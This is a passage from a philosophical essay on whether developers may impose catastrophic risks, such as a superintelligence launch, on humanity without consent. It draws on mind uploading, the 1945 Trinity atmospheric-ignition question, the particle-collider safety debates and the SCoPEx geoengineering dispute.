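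People could also knowingly grant the deciders their places, perhaps as a reward for building the system. Those who agreed would then have no complaint about favouritism. But the deciders cannot agree to this on everyone else's behalf.

### A thousand minds

A plan to preserve people as software might save far fewer than 3 per cent. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy run by ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects that only a few hundred human brains, or perhaps a thousand, will ever be uploaded, most of them from the world's most productive people. These ems would then be copied, and all the ems descended from one person would form a clan, which might have billions or even trillions of members.

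Hanson is forecasting this world, not proposing it, and *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) reports that he gives it odds of only one in a thousand. He also doesn't expect everyone else to die. According to the book's summary, biological humans live comfortably on the margins of em society. Most ems work nearly all the time for wages close to subsistence, and most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. The people left out may well be better off than many of the copies.

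Econlib (2016) raises a good question: if a tiny, hand-picked group supplies all the ems, why would they not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans? Employers would want minds that work hard and do not complain, but most people would not choose humanity's successors on that basis.

Suppose somebody preserved a thousand minds and everyone else died. If the thousand were chosen from eight billion people by a fair draw, each person would have a one in eight million chance of being preserved, so a preserved mind would have to live for 320 million years to bring the average up to 40. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think digital minds could run thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than human ones. At a million times human speed, a mind would experience 320 million years in 320 calendar years. Someone who judges outcomes by adding up subjective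 years could therefore approve of killing practically everyone to preserve a thousand people. Discounting or risk aversion might block this result, but neither accounts for the wrong done to the people killed.

Shulman and Bostrom also note that an exact copy might count either as a new person or as another instance of the original, so it is unclear whether a clan of a billion copies would be a billion survivors or one.

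### Whether an upload survives

These sums all assume that the upload is the same person who was uploaded. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks separately whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Some philosophers think only biological systems can be conscious, while functionalists think anything with the right causal organisation can be.

Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she is conscious. If her consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she would stay conscious throughout.

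He is less sure about identity. Suppose a scanner uploads Dave without damaging his brain, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave naturally seems to be Dave still, and DigiDave a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the biological brain during the scan would have made DigiDave more than a copy.

There is also a strong argument that a person could survive uploading. If a surgeon replaced 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, it would be natural to say that he survived. The surgeon could do the same work in hours, then minutes, and there is no obvious speed at which it would start to kill him. Chalmers is inclined to think that even instant destructive uploading is a form of survival, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. He considers gradual uploading the safest method.

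Other philosophers are divided as well. In a related case, a teletransporter destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent the view that she dies.

If the survivors are uploads, even a small doubt that uploading preserves people makes the 3 per cent deal not worth taking. Its average of 42 years falls below 40 once the probability of preservation is less than about 95 per cent. If uploading does not preserve them, the 3 per cent die with everyone else, and if the uploads are not conscious either, no one is left.

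A company could make a more generous offer by harmlessly scanning all eight billion people before a dangerous launch and promising to run the scans if they died. It could then claim that everyone would be preserved. Chalmers discusses a view, based on Derek Parfit's, on which Dave survives both as BioDave, the biological original, and as DigiDave, the upload. Someone who held this view might accept the offer. But if BioDave thinks DigiDave is only a copy, he will take the offer to mean that he may die and someone else will have his memories.

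People may reasonably take this chance with their own lives. A woman with a few weeks to live could study the arguments and choose destructive uploading, knowing that she will lose only those weeks if the pessimists are right. Her healthy neighbour, who thinks uploading is death, may refuse. No experiment would settle their disagreement, because an upload would claim to be conscious and to be the original person whether or not it was. Chalmers expects that most people will be convinced when they see friends and relatives behave normally after partial uploading. More people would then volunteer, but they would still have no right to upload the neighbour against his will.

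Sometimes one person has to decide for another. The parents of a dying child might choose uploading as a last resort, since the child has almost nothing to lose and cannot yet make the choice himself. A healthy adult has much to lose and can decide for herself. If the deciders upload her without asking, they stake her life on a philosophical theory that she may reject.

### Paying people for the risk

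Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she will share the risk, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if things go well. Under their principle of universal benefit, everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence, and anyone else it could harm, should receive some benefit. This rules out a plan that gives all the gains to the people it saves.

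They also point out that most people would rather be sure of having power over their own lives than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. Anyone this cautious about power would probably refuse the 3 per cent deal too, although it offers a slightly higher average.

The winners could afford to share. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of output would give everyone $40,000 a year. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might get most of what they want from as little as 0.01 per cent of the resources of a vastly richer world.

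But the girl will receive her share only if she survives. Bostrom and colleagues partly allow for this with a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk of harm, especially when the harm would kill them and so rule out compensation afterwards. For a superintelligence, that means paying before the launch, though the money would be of little use to anyone who died soon after. Suppose people asked for $10,000 for each percentage point of risk to their lives. A 10 per cent risk would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, about ten times the world's output in 2017.

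A developer could object that this bill leaves out the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits, could discourage useful innovation. So the developer might offer the girl a chance of a much longer life instead of the money. But that chance is the gamble itself, and the question was what could compensate her for being exposed to it.

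Compensation is also a problem for the ex ante view. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated for the harm they suffer. If a risk was in everybody's interest beforehand, it is unclear what complaint the people it harms could have. Yet most people think an injured pedestrian has a claim to compensation, even if she is better off for living in a society with cars.

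Compensation can sometimes stand in for consent. A government may take a man's land for a railway, although he refused to sell, if it pays him enough to buy another house. Compensation can also help to justify small risks that nearly everyone imposes and benefits from, as when insurers pay the victims of road accidents. But no government may take a man's kidney, even if it pays him, and no payment can bring him back to life if he is killed. The survivors of the 3 per cent deal could not even compensate most of the losers' families, who would usually be dead too. The deciders can make the girl in Azerbaijan, or the adults responsible for her, a generous offer before the launch. That would give them a better reason to agree, but they may still refuse.

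## The 1945 atomic test and the particle colliders

The physicists who set off the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, offered nothing to the people they might be endangering. Three years earlier, some of them had asked whether such an explosion could set fire to the air and kill everyone on Earth. They concluded that it almost certainly could not, and they were right. Half a century later, physicists building particle colliders had to answer similar questions in public. Neither the test nor the colliders destroyed the world, so if the people in charge wronged humanity as a whole, they did so by taking the risk.

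### What the physicists calculated

Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, trace the worry to a 1942 meeting at Berkeley, where Edward Teller pointed out that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance was very low. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Compton recalled that they thought they would need further experiments to rule out the danger.

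To work out how fast nitrogen would burn, physicists needed to know how often two colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, but nobody measured this before the test. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did so only in the 1950s. One of them, Alexander Zucker, said that for security reasons nobody told his group directly why anyone wanted the data. The results were reassuring, since nitrogen fused even less readily than Teller had assumed.

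The best-known calculation, a report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, is dated 14 August 1946, more than a year after the test. Häggström, who regards Trinity as the one striking precedent for risking everyone's life with AI, mistakenly describes the physicists as finishing this report and then going ahead despite its doubts. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. He has not seen it, but he thinks the reasoning before the test was probably similar.

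The three men deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy of the most productive reaction they thought likely. They compared this with the energy that hot electrons lose as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The losses were larger at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Atomic bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, where the safety factor is much higher.

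Even so, they ended by allowing for "some other less simple mode of burning" and called further work "highly desirable". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, and the water would have to contain twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as it does.

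### Three in a million

Few people had heard of the scare until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday supplement. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she reported that Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that the calculations met this condition. He told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

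There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Bethe called the claim nonsense and wrote that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

Bethe had been more guarded earlier. Time quotes him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" in an article for the public. He may only have been polite, since he said in 1982 that "from the first minute" he had not believed in the danger. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller was overstating the earlier uncertainty to make his planned hydrogen bomb sound safe.

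It matters morally which of them was right. If Bethe had already shown that ignition was impossible, the people who ran the test were not gambling with the atmosphere. If Compton really accepted a chance of three in a million, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. That is few compared with the tens of millions killed in the war, but almost none of the people put at risk had given Compton any authority to decide how much risk was acceptable.

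### Who knew and who decided

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported in August 1944 that a full-scale test would probably be desirable. *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (Anders, 1988) found that Franklin Roosevelt approved this report on 30 December, in a meeting that lasted a little over half an hour and was mostly about other things. Anders doubts that the meeting even covered the test. Harry Truman had a 45-minute briefing in April 1945 and approved the test by not objecting to it, a role Groves later called "noninterference".

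Nothing in Anders's account suggests that either president heard about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to a reader of Wellerstein's blog, the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg claims there is no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian officials. The lack of a record does not settle the question, because Groves preferred to give instructions by word of mouth. Groves certainly knew of the risk. In a recollection reposted on Slashdot, he says he became "a bit annoyed" when Fermi began offering bets before the test. The bets were reportedly on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, and the others took them as a joke. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was startled by the length of the flash and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

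Adolf Hitler may have been told more about the risk of an unstoppable chain reaction than either American president. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would be sure to stop, and got no clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". According to Nautilus, Germany did not pursue a bomb in earnest because its scientists doubted that they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this risk.

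People living near the test site faced a more ordinary danger from fallout. Before the test, two Los Alamos scientists warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to evacuate. According to the National Security Archive, Groves took some interest in precautions because he wanted to avoid legal problems, but he was also committed to secrecy. The army did not warn residents before the dust fell. Until 2025, Congress's compensation scheme for fallout victims did not cover people exposed by the Trinity test.

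### Secrecy and the race with Germany

Wartime secrecy explains why nobody asked the public, but not why nobody told the president, if nobody did. Groves and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed Truman on the bomb, the most closely guarded secret of the war, including its cost and its effect on foreign relations, and they could have briefly mentioned the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere.

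The race with Germany is a stronger excuse for starting the project than for carrying out the test, because Germany surrendered more than two months before Trinity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944, once he learned that the Germans were not building a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the other scientists "worked harder" after Germany's defeat.

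By then they had different reasons. The bomb might end the war with Japan without an invasion, and Anders adds that it was likely to strengthen the American position in negotiations after the war. People were dying in Asia every day, so more would have died during a long delay to measure nitrogen fusion. This is a serious argument for going ahead, but it is different from the argument that they were in a race. Nobody else was about to explode a bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949.

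### "If we do not, someone worse will"

This argument applies unusually well to atmospheric ignition. If an American bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air, so could a German one, so an American test would add almost nothing to the danger if a German test was certain to follow. Once Germany was out of the war, the same reasoning favoured waiting. American physicists could have used the time to measure the missing quantity, and they could have shared a bad result with Soviet colleagues, who had as much reason as anyone to avoid ignition.

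AI developers use the argument too. Häggström lists it among the likely reasons companies keep building systems they believe are dangerous, along with each company's belief that humanity will be better off if that company gets there first. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind to do this, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later did not trust OpenAI. Each new company also gave the others another rival to worry about. Häggström says that explaining this behaviour does not excuse it.

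Part of the danger from AI may be the same for every builder, as the risk of igniting nitrogen in the atmosphere was in 1945. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even the most conscientious company gains little by launching first. The argument for launching first is stronger where the danger depends on how careful the builder is. Suppose a careful company's launch would carry a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone and its rival's a 20 per cent risk, and that whoever launches first prevents the other from launching. If the company holds back and the rival launches with probability q, the risk is 20 per cent times q, so the company makes people safer by launching only if q is above one half.

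If the first launch does not prevent the second, the company increases the total risk. If both launches are certain and their risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the company had stayed out. The company would also estimate all three numbers itself, with a commercial interest in each. And q is not fixed, because a rival may hurry when it sees the company hurrying.

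If launching really would reduce a danger that people already face, the argument is good, and the company would be like the rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm. Even then, it should prefer an agreement that stops both launches, if one is available, and should ask the people at risk if there is time.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who objects to chemical weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a keener man will take it. Williams did not think this settled what George should do, but George could reasonably claim to be slowing the work down by taking a post that would be filled anyway. Someone who founds a new AI company can't make this claim on the same grounds, because they are adding a laboratory rather than filling an existing post.

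Without such an effect on the danger, the argument only shifts blame. If a looter takes a television that the next looter would have taken, he has still stolen it. The shopkeeper is no worse off than if he had left it, but she can still ask him to give it back.

### The colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began operating in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a collision might change empty space into a different state and destroy everything in it.

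In 1999 Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, one of whom led an experiment at RHIC, to review these possibilities, and the laboratory published their report. They argued that established theory made all three extremely implausible. They also noted that cosmic rays, particles from space with comparable energies, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. CERN's reviewers, most of them CERN physicists, estimated in 2008 that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth had already equalled about 100,000 LHC programmes.

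The cosmic-ray argument had two weaknesses. First, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the Earth, whereas a collider might make a slow one that stayed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008 by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones and have still survived. Second, nobody is left on a destroyed planet to notice its destruction, so the Earth's survival could be a selection effect. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom replied in 2005 that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late.

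All this was far more open than Trinity, though the laboratories needed some prodding. In a comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on such risks says that the bomb's own physicists raised the worry about ignition and took it fairly seriously, whereas outsiders raised the worry about colliders and physicists resisted it "until it became embarrassing".

Some of the outsiders went to court. Walter Wagner, who had already failed to stop RHIC, sued with Luis Sancho in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the LHC. A judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court agreed in 2010, holding that the two men had not shown a credible threat of harm and that the American government did not control CERN. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected another complaint in 2010 because the woman who brought it had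 not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. The court held that the size of the feared damage did not excuse her from doing so.

These rulings seem sensible, since otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster. But as a result, no court weighed the evidence about the risk. The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in 2009 that judges who cannot assess the physics could still examine the people who did, for instance by asking whether the reviewers had a stake in the result. CERN's twenty member governments had at least agreed to build the machine, but most of the world's people lived in countries with no vote on CERN's council.

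### When the calculation may be wrong

The physicist Adrian Kent argued in a 2004 paper that bounds drawn from cosmic rays and other astronomical evidence were not reassuring enough by themselves, though he did not dispute the theoretical case for RHIC's safety. One group had put the probability of a strangelet catastrophe at no more than two in 100 million. Among six billion people, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and no government would license a physics experiment that it expected to kill that many bystanders. The most conservative bound in Brookhaven's own review allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

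These are upper limits, so the true risk might well have been zero. Kent argued that nobody should treat such a limit as proof of safety. He calculated that to match existing policy on radiation hazards, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about one in a thousand trillion, even without counting future generations. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit before an experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to check that it met the limit. Compton's threshold, if he had one, would have met the first requirement but not the requirement for an independent check.

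Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg found a deeper problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate a tiny risk, they are really giving the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the risk given such a mistake is one in a thousand, the possibility of error alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. A more precise calculation barely helps, because nearly all the risk comes from that possibility.

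Nuclear physicists have made errors of this kind. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not add to the yield. The fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

A reassuring argument can still be strong under this formula, because a flawed proof may have a true conclusion and P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, can be extremely small. An arithmetical slip in the LHC report would not by itself imply a one in a thousand chance of doomsday. Independent arguments also add safety, since one may hold if another fails. The collider reviewers had several. The physicists at Trinity had fewer, though the bomb fell so far short of the temperature needed to ignite the atmosphere that many mistakes would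 have made no difference. AI developers have nothing comparable. Cosmic rays have caused high-energy collisions for billions of years, but there is no such natural record for superintelligence, and no accepted theory rules out disaster.

### Wronged by a risk that came to nothing

It was physically impossible for the test to ignite the atmosphere, so in one sense nobody was ever in danger of that. But people have to act on what they know. A man who points a revolver at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, without knowing whether it is loaded, does something terrible even if it is empty.

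It is harder to say what the stranger has lost. Stephen Perry argues that exposing someone to a risk is not in itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein thinks it is, because it makes a person's prospects worse. John Oberdiek thinks the wrong lies in reducing someone's safe options, for example by laying a trap on a path they might have taken. None of this works very well if the gun was empty all along, because the stranger's prospects had not really changed and every path was safe.

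A simpler explanation is that the gunman treated her life as his to gamble with. The ruler who secretly put an infertility drug in the water also wronged people without changing their lives. On this view the Trinity physicists may have wronged people too, though far less than the gunman did, because they had looked into the danger, thought it negligible, and had a serious purpose.

Before the underwater bomb test of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" seemed very weak. He was not really afraid that the sea would explode, but he worried that people would turn against science if they later learned how flimsy the evidence had been.

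### Driving, compensation and fair exchange

A right not to be put at risk by others would seem to forbid driving, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick could find no principled way to decide, within a theory of natural rights, how small a risk must be to be permissible. He considered three policies towards a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person who does it compensates anyone he injures, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, injured or not.

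Nozick thought that compensating victims is often not enough, because some acts frighten people who never become victims. If anyone could break your arm as long as he paid you afterwards, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did, and nobody would pay you for the worry. That worry is a reason to forbid such acts. The argument is awkward to apply to Trinity because secrecy kept people from being afraid, and a general who hides a danger should not be in a better moral position than one who announces it.

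He also held that people who forbid a risky act may owe compensation to the person they stop. If a society bans an epileptic from driving because he might have a seizure, it should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, since driving is an ordinary activity that matters to most people. It owes nothing to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on his neighbours. An AI company that had to cancel a launch would be much more like the roulette player than the epileptic, though patients who were counting on its cures might have a better claim to compensation.

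Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but he allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This explains well why driving is permissible. A pedestrian never agreed to any particular car passing her, but she also rides in cars or eats food that came by lorry, and other people bear similar risks for her benefit. The law also requires drivers to pass a test and carry insurance.

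A system like this can be unfair. People who live beside a motorway may take most of the risk and get little of the benefit, and Hansson's condition would give them a complaint even if the road saves lives overall. The colliders come close to meeting the condition, because the risk was the same for everyone and the laboratories publish what they discover. A rancher downwind of Trinity does not seem to have been part of any fair exchange, since the dust fell on her and she did not know what she was being exposed to.

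An AI launch that could kill everyone differs in two ways from the general exchange of risks and benefits that comes with new technology, though the company might argue that it belongs to that exchange. Drivers endanger one another, but most people cannot expose the company's directors to a similar risk. Someone who loses out from one ordinary risk can also expect to gain from others later, whereas a launch that killed everyone would end the exchange before those who bore the risk could benefit.

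## Solar geoengineering and the demand for everyone's consent

Häggström thinks the closest analogy to deploying superhuman AI may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, because it too could have enormous effects on practically everyone. In one form, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material about 20 kilometres up, creating a haze of fine particles that reflects a little sunlight back into space, as large volcanic eruptions do. Aerosol injection would be far cheaper than converting the world to renewable energy, which Clark (2023) expects to cost trillions of dollars a year. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans, and the cooling would not restore the old climate everywhere. Some regions might get less rain than they depend on.

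One country could cool the whole planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere, and nobody could opt out by moving. A successor AI would be the same in both respects. But people could stop the injections. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. In *Maintenance Required*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2014) warns that ethicists may overlook problems like this, which arise only after geoengineering has begun. If greenhouse gases had kept building up in the meantime, a sudden stop would bring back within a few years the warming that the haze had held off for decades. The longer people relied on the haze without cutting emissions, the more harmful stopping would be. They could still choose to stop, but people living under a successor AI might not have that choice.

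### The balloon at Kiruna

Harvard researchers led by Frank Keutsch planned a small outdoor test, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a balloon would have released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, and the team would have measured how they spread. In *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, Keutsch compares this release to less than a minute of flight by a Boeing 747. The team first wanted to test the balloon without particles in June 2021, from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna in northern Sweden. On its website, the Keutsch Group promised not to fly unless an independent advisory committee set up by Harvard recommended it.

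Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people. In late February 2021 the Saami Council and several Swedish environmental groups asked the committee to cancel the flight. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Saami Council warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. According to Swedes in the States, the council also objected that a committee with no Swedish member would decide whether the project went ahead.

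The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which runs Esrange, at first defended the flight as only a test of equipment in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), dated 7 March. By the end of the month it had called the flight off, saying that scientists were divided about geoengineering. The committee recommended public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, which would probably delay the launch until 2022, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The balloon never flew, and the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, according to the Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx*. On 18 March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment.

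The test flight would have harmed nobody. Stratospheric balloon flights are common, with more than 300 in 2019 by one estimate. If people need to consent only to physical risks, the flight hardly needed the Saami's consent. But they were objecting to the technology that the flight would help to develop. Some critics argue that geoengineering research creates its own momentum towards deployment. If they are right, an early, harmless step may be the last one that a small community can stop.

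The Saami Council's demands also went beyond its own territory. In its *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*, the Council said there were no acceptable reasons for allowing the project "in Sweden or elsewhere". Nobody had asked farmers in much hotter countries, who might one day want the cooling, whether they agreed. The Saami themselves have interests on both sides. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) counts Indigenous peoples among those most vulnerable both to climate change and to any side effects of geoengineering.

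The climate economist Gernot Wagner drew a different lesson from the cancellation, warning in Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (2024) that responsible researchers who hold back leave "ample room for irresponsible actors". Companies have been less hesitant than Harvard. Make Sunsets, a small American firm, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities. Another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles.

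Governments have agreed on very little about geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding moratorium that exempts small scientific studies. At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in early 2024, countries of the global South blocked what the HOME! Alliance (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, calls a push to legitimise it. Those talks did not settle who, if anyone, may authorise an injection.

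### Why one refusal stops everything

Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines by British academics, geoengineering researchers should "notify, consult, and ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of the people their work affects. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes, informed consent allows one patient with no expertise to overrule any number of doctors. This works because her refusal doesn't stop the doctors from treating other patients. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet for everyone, so if each person had the same veto, one refusal would block it for all.

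If any one person's refusal can block a project of this kind, none will ever go ahead. Even if each of the eight billion people alive had only a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be only about 0.03 per cent. People would also have reason to refuse projects they wanted, because anyone could withhold her consent until the others paid her for it.

Requiring unanimous consent to any change also protects whatever is already happening. Suppose an injection has been running for thirty years. Stopping it would change everybody's climate, just as starting it did, so one person could insist that it continue. The rule therefore gives great power to whoever acts first.

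But if refusal has no effect, Hansson argued, people are not giving informed consent. He has two further objections to applying the medical idea to groups. One is that nobody can say exactly who is affected, so nobody knows whom to ask. The other, which he considers more important than the veto, is that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. The Saami could oppose the flight, but they had no say in whether Harvard should study something else. Likewise, a company that asked the world to vote yes or no on its successor AI would already have ruled out a slower project or a less powerful machine.

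The philosopher Jukka Varelius thinks informed consent can still have a place in collective decisions. He accepts that individual members of a group should sometimes have a veto. Otherwise, he would give each person a say in proportion to her stake in the decision. He finds it counter-intuitive, for instance, that someone could forbid others to use land they need to survive when the land means nothing to her. On his view, a farmer who may lose her harvest should have more say over an aerosol injection than someone who merely prefers a bluer sky.

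This seems fairer than either a universal veto or no say at all. But somebody has to measure the interests, and whoever does would have much of the power, because people will disagree about how a threat to their health compares with a threat to their way of life. If an AI company did the measuring, the people exposed to the risk would be relying on those who decide whether to take it to judge how much their lives counted.

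### Three models of consent

In his fuller 2016 treatment, *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong complains that people who demand consent rarely say what kind they mean. He distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. He thinks explicit consent, the kind used in medicine, is practically impossible to obtain from everyone a stratospheric aerosol injection would affect, and strictly impossible once future generations are included.

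Implied consent is inferred from what people already accept. If they live with one technology that carries a certain risk, officials might infer that they accept another with a similar risk. Wong doubts this inference for three reasons. Nobody knows the risks of geoengineering well enough to compare them with those of another technology. People may tolerate a danger in something they buy that they would not tolerate from a government. The inference also leaves the decision to the experts who make the comparison.

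Hypothetical consent depends on the conditions under which one imagines people deciding. Wong doubts that any description of those conditions would be acceptable to everyone, because people have incompatible ideas of a good life and a good society, and geoengineering affects both.

He also argues that each model suits a different view of politics. People who think decisions are legitimate only if those affected help make them will want explicit consent. People who are content to let elected representatives decide may find hypothetical consent to the institutions enough. Wong therefore asks people either to defend their political ideal openly or to choose a model that suits the particular technology and the beliefs of the people it affects. He does not say which is better.

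Wong is right that a project is not illegitimate just because explicit consent is impractical to get. But his flexible standard of consent protects people only if those who want to act cannot choose a version they already satisfy. Otherwise, an AI company could count the use of its products as implied consent, and an autocrat could say that his subjects would agree if they understood.

### What could replace individual consent

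A community could consent collectively. Wong quotes Kyle Whyte, who holds that researchers must seek the consent of Indigenous peoples through their own laws and ways of deciding, in a process that both sides design together. This protects a small group whose interests a national majority might ignore. It does not protect a member who disagrees with her community, and it works best for local effects. The Saami had a strong claim to refuse a flight from Kiruna and a much weaker one to stop the same flight from Arizona. If every community on Earth could refuse an injection, the veto problem would return, with thousands of possible vetoes instead of billions.

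States could consent on their citizens' behalf. David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, whom Wong discusses, no longer insist on informed consent for geoengineering. They would accept a decision by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Fewer than two hundred governments would be involved, so they could negotiate, and citizens of democracies could at least punish their own government for a bad decision. People whose rulers do not represent them would gain little from this. Unanimity would still be hard to reach. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agreed would be only 14 per cent.

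A right to be heard is less demanding than a veto. The deciders would have to explain their plans, listen to objections and answer them, and Hansson would also let people help shape the plans. This right does not include the power to stop a project, although in Sweden it came close to providing it. The committee could only advise Harvard, and the Harvard Crimson reports that the committee was preparing a "listening-based engagement activity" when the flight was called off. The researchers had promised to follow the committee's advice, which helped. A company racing its rivals might listen to objections and launch anyway. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, including the committee's first chair, Louise Bedsworth, think standard or central rules set in advance could reduce such conflicts (*Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, 2024).

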